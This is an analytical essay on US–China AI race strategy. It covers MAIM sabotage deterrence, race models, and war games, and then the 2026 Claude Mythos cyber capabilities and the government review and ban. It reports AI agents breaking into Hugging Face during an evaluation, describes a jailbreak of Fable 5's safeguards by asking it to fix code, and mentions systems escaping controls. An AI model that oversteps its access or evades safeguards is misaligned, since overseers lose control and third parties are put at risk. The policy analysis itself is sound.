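Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to notice and act. The first point is fair, since governments would fear each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a policy of attacking dangerous projects makes a false alarm much more dangerous. In an early critique, Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

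Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. The MIRI essay points out that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but the threat must already work before other states will accept inspections.

### Stopping the project

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier version of their work, and companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but never halted them. He admits that this is a limited sample.

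Stopping a whole national effort by force would be harder still. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on a few enormous sites and on fragile supply chains, which a powerful state could block for months or years. Both claims may be true, since an attacker might be able to delay a rival's most advanced project without being able to destroy its AI industry.

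Whether a delay is long enough for a state to catch up depends on the size of its rival's lead. A six-month delay can be enough if the state is three months behind, but not if it is two years behind.

The RAND critics found a deeper problem, which holds even if sabotage works perfectly. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it has little more to lose by defying the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that defiance does leave the state worse off, because it has to spend heavily on protection and faces increasingly severe measures. They add that the threat is useful even against a determined state if it steers the state towards less dangerous methods.

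However, the penalty can exceed the loss of the project only if the threatening state is willing to attack other targets. Strategists distinguish *denial*, which makes an action fail, from *punishment*, which harms the actor even if the action succeeds. MAIM starts as denial, but the less likely sabotage is to work, the more MAIM has to rely on punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

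### Whether the rival believes the threat

An attacker has to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be a more serious provocation. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also observe that governments now regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, so a threat to bomb one may sound like a bluff.

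Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. They argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They also think a state can prove its resolve by escalating gradually.

The lower steps are believable because a state can take them at little risk and easily deny them, but the same qualities make them poor warnings. If engineers mistake covert sabotage for a technical fault, their government learns nothing about the rival's resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter without anyone knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage itself discourages a project. But a state that wants to send a warning has to let the other side know who sent it.

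China may also not want to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to make better use of them. Sabotaging American projects would undermine that plan.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of each main step in the argument for MAIM. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they would, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's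 judgements, but they show that MAIM can be improbable even if each step is more likely than not.

### Whether a state that holds back is safe

A threat gives a state no reason to comply if the state expects to be attacked anyway. This is a particular problem for MAIM, which asks both sides to leave their AI projects exposed. Under MAD, as Mazarr notes, each side could be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, so its rival gained nothing by striking first. AI projects offer no such protection, so a state that keeps its data centres vulnerable has to trust its rival to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, and not to attack a harmless one just to get ahead.

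Each state must also know that the other is holding back. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to sabotage American projects would probably agree to limit its own if the United States slowed down. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. They call the idea speculative, and verification by agreement has its own problems.

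Mazarr would drop the threat and have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He is less worried about a sudden bid for dominance, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields. If so, there may never be a moment when attacking looks urgent. But he recognises that leaders who believe in such a moment might act on that belief even if it is wrong.

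### Acting on an uncertain report

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors as *Superintelligence Strategy*, gives an example in which Beijing overtakes the American laboratories and comes close to building an AI that can improve itself. Suppose Washington has only an uncertain report of this. The figures below are invented.

American analysts had thought there was a 5 per cent chance of such a breakthrough this year. Their sources would report a real breakthrough 80 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one in 10 per cent of years without one. In 1,000 such years, the sources would correctly report 40 of the 50 breakthroughs and wrongly report 95 in the other 950 years. So only 40 of the 135 reports, or about 30 per cent, would be true.

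In this example, American leaders rate the loss from Chinese dominance at 100. An attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and would provoke retaliation that they rate as a loss of 10, whether or not the report is true.

| Choice | Loss if the report is true (30%) | Loss if it is false (70%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Attack now | 10 + half of 100 = 60 | 10 | 25 |

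Washington would do better to attack, even though it thinks the report is probably false. In general, attacking beats doing nothing when

probability that the report is true × chance that the attack works × loss from dominance > cost of the attack

With these figures, attacking becomes attractive once the report is more than 20 per cent likely to be true. That threshold depends heavily on how afraid the leaders are. If they trust their nuclear weapons to protect them, as James Fearon thinks they should, they might rate the loss at 40 instead of 100. The threshold then rises to 50 per cent, and the same evidence no longer leads them to attack.

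When an attack costs less, a smaller chance of a breakthrough is enough to justify it. Suppose a covert operation costs only 1 and has a one-in-four chance of success. With the loss back at 100, the operation is worthwhile if the chance of a breakthrough is above 4 per cent. Washington put that chance at 5 per cent before it received any report, so the operation would be worthwhile even without one. Mueller argues more generally that even a tiny chance of success may justify an attack that costs little.

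Washington could also wait for better information. Suppose another month of spying would settle whether the report is true, and an attack would be just as effective then. Washington would attack only if the report were true, so its expected loss would be 30 per cent of 60, or 18, which is lower than if it attacked now. But the project could get beyond reach during the month. On these figures, Washington should still wait unless it thinks the chance of that is above about 58 per cent. If a recursion takes years, as Hendrycks and Khoja think it may, there is time to check. If it takes days or weeks, which Abecassis considers possible, a frightened government may feel that it has to attack first.

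Beijing can make the same calculation. If it expects an American attack, it has a reason to strike first, and Washington knows this. Arnold fears such reasoning could lead to war even if neither side is close to superintelligence.

Mueller describes three ways a government can try to make an attack on its projects less attractive: protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival and reward it for holding back. In the example, protection lowers the attacker's chance of success, the threat of retaliation raises the harm it expects to suffer for attacking, and reassurance lowers the loss it expects from being behind.

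MAIM deliberately limits the first approach, because deterrence by sabotage requires projects that a rival can stop. In the example, if better protection cut the sabotage's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent, Washington would need to think the report at least 50 per cent likely to be true before attacking, up from 20 per cent. It would then not act on a report it thought 30 per cent likely to be true, but it would also find it harder to stop a real bid for dominance. Some RAND researchers accept this trade-off. Mazarr's strategy centres on resilience, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

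Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic. Protection can look like preparation for a sprint. In the example, if news that Beijing was moving its laboratories underground raised Washington's confidence in the report from 30 to 60 per cent, Washington would again prefer to attack.

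## Race models and war games

A government that fears a rival's progress can also hurry its own project and skip some of the safety work, rather than attack. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models, a laboratory race between pairs of volunteers, and war games in which officials and experts act out a crisis. A mathematical model can show which of Washington's and Beijing's beliefs matter and how the result changes with the assumptions, but it cannot predict what either government will do.

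### A race that the less careful can win

The best-known model is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which *AI and Society* published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner switches its system on.

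A team receives:

- 1 if its own AI works;
- 1 − *e* if another team's AI works;
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The variable *e* is *enmity*, or how much a team minds another team winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship would put *e* close to 1.

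Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap, Δ. A gap of 0.3 means that the follower can draw level by giving up 0.3 more safety than the leader does. The leader can work out how careful it can afford to be:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only with a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. A follower that just manages to overtake has an AI that works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so this is its payoff.
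3. A follower that lets the leader win gets (1 − *e*) × *s*.
4. The follower therefore stays behind if *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. For a gap of 0.3:

| | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
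|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of disaster | 70% | 40% |
| Follower's payoff if it overtakes | 0 | 0.3 |
| Follower's payoff if the leader wins | 0 | 0.3 |

The last two rows are equal, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader in the second case chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could overtake and get just under 0.5, more than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, Δ/*e*, for the winner's safety.

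In the model, a smaller gap makes the race more dangerous, and so does greater enmity. The direction of these effects is more useful than the percentages, which are not estimates of the danger from AI, since nobody knows how to measure Δ or *e* for the United States and China.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The leader expects to win, so how much it would hate losing doesn't affect the result. It has to cut corners on safety because the follower would otherwise gamble to stop it. In this model, a leading country can therefore take more safety precautions if it makes its victory less frightening to its rival.

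### Why it can be worse to know

A report that a rival has nearly caught up can raise the danger even if it is true. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and each team knows every team's. They draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose μ is 2 and *e* is 1. A team with a capability of 1.9 that knows only its own strength expects to win, and its safety level in the model is 0.95. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 1.8, its safety level falls to 0.1, because it now knows that a small loss of speed would make it lose the race.

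Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ | *e* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest here, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by taking a risk. Neither of the other two columns is always safer than the other. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so a dangerous winner appears only if both teams are weak. When both teams know each other's capabilities as well, a dangerous winner appears whenever the two are close. As skill becomes more important, two weak teams become less likely than two close ones, and public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. In the second row, where skill and enmity are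 both low, public knowledge is safer.

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When μ and *e* are both 1 and the teams have full information, the average risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

A false report that the gap has narrowed can have the same effect as a true one. At *e* = 0.5, if the real gap is 0.3 but the leader thinks it is 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the chance of disaster doubles from 40 to 80 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 led many Americans to think China was closer than they had assumed. In this model, that belief alone would have been a reason to spend less time on safety.

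### How much a small lead matters

In the original model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it. If one state's score exceeds the other's by a lead *L*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *L*))

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, with the same formula for the leader's safety.

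More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. In a less decisive race, it is safer for both states to know how strong the other is, because a weak state that knows it is far behind will not take a desperate gamble. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private only if small leads matter a great deal. In one example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it becomes more dangerous when *m* reaches 6. But in the limit without luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent for these figures whether capabilities are public or private. Their "curse of too much information" is therefore quite sensitive to the numbers chosen.

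Decisiveness here means how surely a small lead wins the race. A decisive strategic advantage belongs under enmity instead, because it affects how much a state minds losing. An intelligence explosion could raise both decisiveness and enmity. A lead of a few weeks might settle who wins, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the winner might then turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. A government that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has two reasons to cut corners, even if it is wrong to expect one.

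Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases:

| | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| **States close together** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Space race after Sputnik: high risk |
| **States far apart** | American and Soviet long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk | States that gave up nuclear weapons by treaty: low risk |

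The missile case shows how a bluff can drive a rival to build more weapons. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the Americans would think they were behind and give way. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

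These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit, and "risk" means different things in different boxes. The missile race and the space race were also closely linked, since the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet long-range missile. That makes it hard to treat one as a public contest between near equals and the other as a secret contest between unequal rivals.

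They also use the atomic bomb as an example of decisiveness rising during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they worked faster and in greater secrecy. The timing fits the model, but by 1942 the United States was also at war, which would also have led to faster work and greater secrecy.

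The results get worse if the model also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because both states may test dangerous systems during the race. Each state still faces danger from the other, so its own precautions protect it less, and both invest less in safety. This version seems closer to AI development, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, long before anyone had won the race.

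### When waiting is possible

In these models, a state chooses its level of safety once and then races, but real governments can delay using a technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this option. In each round, a state can deploy the technology or wait, which gives it a chance to learn more. If it deploys, it can use its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands well. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides. The technology is safe once a state has reached the highest level of knowledge.

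A follower can then gamble now, wait and learn, or give up. If enmity is moderate, or if the follower's technology is too weak to win, it waits, and the danger is low until it catches up. But a follower that hates the idea of losing and has a reasonable chance of winning may gamble immediately with technology it barely understands. The danger then falls when it catches up, because it can compete with something it has learned to use safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this with a foot race. Runners who are level near the finish won't risk disqualification for cheating, and one hopelessly behind gives up, but a runner only somewhat behind may be tempted to take a short cut.

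This contradicts the simpler model, in which close races are always the most dangerous. Hatz's review says that Stafford and colleagues show the particular dangers of closely matched competitors, but their paper finds that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one. The results differ because a state that has caught up can only try to go faster in the simpler model, but can also wait for a safer version in theirs.

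Which version fits AI depends partly on whether a follower can use an inferior system to win. A frustrated follower is dangerous if an AI slightly behind the frontier can still give a state a lasting military advantage, but has less reason to gamble if only the best system matters. Enmity matters in either case, and Stafford and colleagues find that raising it never makes the race safer.

They also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster of more than about 20 per cent, neither state uses that version until the follower catches up or one of them masters the technology. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster,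 because both states would stop waiting. Further improvements would then lower it, because both states would already be using their most powerful versions. When enmity is high, states already tolerate greater risks, so a safety improvement is less likely to backfire.

All these figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available to them. Suspicious governments might do worse.

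Governments might also make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons.

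### Racing and pacing

In two models from autumn 2026, companies can slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), while safety knowledge improves over time. A firm that gets ahead of safety knowledge earns more than its rival but exposes both to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The danger grows as the leader gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

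When the danger is moderate, the same two firms can end up either both racing or both keeping to a pace that safety research can handle. Both situations are stable because neither firm wants to change course alone. The bad outcome, racing, remains possible even if safety research advances almost as quickly as AI can.

This is close to the stag hunt. Two governments with identical interests, technology and fears could race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. News of an advance might switch them from one to the other just by changing those expectations. But the model describes firms, and a government that could disarm its rival would have more to gain from secretly racing ahead than a company has from a better product.

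*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a two-firm race model by Fudenberg and Koh. It reports that low danger leads to perpetual racing, that high danger rules it out, and that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

*Racing to the Precipice* found that it was often better for rivals not to know each other's strength. But the teams in its model could use that knowledge only to decide how many corners to cut on safety. If rivals can slow down together, each needs to see whether the other has sped up so that it can respond. Whether a government should tell its rival about a breakthrough therefore depends on what the rival can do with the news. If the two have a working arrangement for restraint, openness helps maintain it. Without one, the same announcement may prompt the rival to speed up.

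### An experimental race

People may not behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and asked each to choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. But unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

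Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers also looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most consistent was that players copied each other. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development rose by about 80 per cent after an opponent's unsafe choice. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

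The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those further behind made more unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect was absent or slightly reversed. The researchers chose these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

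Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated which strategies would spread if players imitated successful ones. At low risk, players did best by always being unsafe. At medium risk, they did best by starting unsafe and then copying the opponent, and at high risk by starting safe and then copying. If governments behave at all like this, a rival's first visible act matters a great deal, because each side then copies the other.

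But governments may well behave differently, because they have ministries that disagree, can talk to each other as they compete, and answer to people who would suffer from a mistake. The experiment also left out the shared danger that makes AI races worrying, since only the player who took the risks could suffer the setback.

### What war games can show

In a war game, people who know something about government respond to an invented crisis. The players can argue, misunderstand each other and come up with options that no modeller thought of. But the designers choose what to tell the players at the start, and that choice can decide the outcome.

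Intelligence Rising is a game, first developed by researchers in 2018, in which players explore possible AI futures by playing governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games over four years. For that paper, a specialist in collecting expert judgements questioned the game's three senior facilitators. They reported that races were destabilising and that players often negotiated international agreements, but these proved fragile.

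These findings suggest that people can race and look for restraint in the same crisis. But they rest on the recollections of three people who ran the games. Intelligence Rising is also partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so players who come away believing that races are dangerous may have picked up that belief from the game's designers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of an American and Chinese race to automate AI research. Such exercises help make a scenario more believable by revealing moves that its writers had missed. They are much weaker evidence that the scenario will happen, because the players start by accepting that AI will improve very quickly, which a real president might at first doubt.

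RAND has run the largest series of games, called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run takes two hours, so the average group had about 13 players. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on the scenario Two Moonshots, explains that players receive news of an acute crisis for American security that also signals where AI is heading. They act as a committee of the National Security Council, under a simulated national security adviser, and recommend a response.

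The number of runs varies widely between scenarios. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of Robot Insurgency. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises on Viral Uplift, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic. The exercises had 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists.

Agreement across a handful of war games is weak evidence because it can easily happen by chance. If each group chose between two options by tossing a coin, four groups would all agree one time in eight, and ten groups about one time in 500. Agreement across ten games would therefore be much stronger evidence, though the groups might still agree because they had all received the same briefing.

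The choice of crisis also affects the discussion. A committee that hears about an accidental pandemic will discuss AI as a danger, perhaps one that other countries share. If the same people heard that China had secretly automated its AI research, they would probably talk about catching up. Neither discussion would show how officials view AI when no one has framed the problem for them.

RAND's format also puts all the players on the American side. This is a sensible way to test whether the US government is prepared, and two hours may be realistic for a busy committee. But the format cannot show whether an American response would lead to escalation, because that depends on how Chinese leaders interpret it. For example, a group might recommend moving the laboratories to a secure site as a purely defensive step, without anyone having to decide how China would see it.

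Games with players on both sides do produce such reactions, including the mutual sabotage that David Abecassis saw. But the players don't risk their careers or a nuclear war, and they know the game will end that afternoon. This may make them bolder than real leaders, but it could also make them more willing to sign agreements that a parliament or party congress would reject.

A better test would change one fact at a time. Researchers could give 40 groups the same crisis, telling a random half that the rival is one month behind and the rest that it is two years behind. If the groups with the closer rival approved more shortcuts on safety, that would support the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Testing the model by Stafford and colleagues would require groups to play the country that is behind and to have a weaker system ready to use. Researchers could also vary whether a breakthrough came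 with evidence that the new system had escaped its controls. This would help separate the effect of thinking AI is powerful from the effect of thinking it is dangerous.

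## Claude Mythos Preview and the governments' response

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too risky to sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to break into a computer. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser.

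Anthropic gave three examples, all of which the software's developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

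Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, not a hacking tool, and attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Any company that trains a model to program better may therefore also make it better at hacking, even without intending to.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it gave defenders a head start by offering the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It said it would not release a model of this class to everyone until it had safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In the same announcement, Anthropic called the new abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which gave officials arguments for both caution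 and competition.

### What the British government measured

The main independent evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. In one set of tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". On the expert-level tests, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

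A real attack strings many such steps together, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

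A small improvement in reliability can make a large difference to a model's chance of completing a long attack, even if it hardly shows in tests of single skills. If every step had the same independent chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need about a 96 per cent chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten. At 98 per cent, it would finish about half the time.

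In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Chance could explain the rise from three to six, but the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

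These simulations were easier than most real targets. Nobody was defending the networks, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it network access and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

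In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by May both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded the faster trend.

### Washington changes its mind

The Trump administration dismissed AI safety during its first year. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, recalls Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocking the idea. He says they began to take it more seriously within about a month, after Anthropic started briefing people on Mythos. Gewirtz is hardly neutral, since he had tried to get AI safety onto the US–China agenda, but the administration's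 actions that spring support his account.

In May several large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The White House also drafted an executive order on reviewing new models before release. Trump was due to sign it in late May but called off the ceremony a few hours before.

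The delay shows how belief in a race can weaken a measure prompted by fear of the technology. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to concern that the order would harm American competitiveness. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders. Earlier drafts had asked companies for 90 days of early access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the final order asked for 30.

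A 90-day wait before release would probably have reduced the United States' lead in research much less than its lead in released products. An American government testing centre put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models. A 90-day wait would use up more than a third of an eight-month lead in released products, and a 30-day wait about an eighth. But companies can keep training new models during a review, and rivals cannot copy the outputs of an unreleased model.

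Trump signed the order on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its text, which sets up the review as follows:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models".
- The developer of such a model gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
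- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary. The order says explicitly that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

Other parts of the order deal with cyber defence. Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reports that Mythos had alarmed Wall Street as well as officials. The order put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The administration wanted early access to the covered models but also wanted more people to use them, and the order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate.

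The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several gaps in the order. Developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the dangers, and the order provides no new money. The clearinghouse would also gather information about unrepaired flaws in one place, making it an attractive target for spies.

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which has a different emphasis. It calls for faster development and use of AI in national security and directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. It also requires that people be able to control the systems agencies adopt.

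### The ban of 12 June and its reversal

In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards for general use. If a user asks it about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, for a limited group of institutions.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately separate its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

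The department had not explained its security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had apparently learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that this revealed only a few minor flaws and that GPT-5.5 could do the same. It also said that no developer could make a model completely jailbreak-proof, so the same standard would stop all new releases. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the jailbreak was.

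The ban may also have stemmed partly from a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In March the department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company wanted limits on military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, places the ban in this series of actions against the company. Her source also says that while discussing the June order, officials had considered barring foreign nationals from working on such models, so some of them evidently wanted this kind of control before anyone reported a jailbreak.

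But the administration's feud with Anthropic cannot explain why OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, also had to hold back a model. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later it lifted the remaining controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that companies no longer needed a licence to export them.

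In return, Anthropic promised to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

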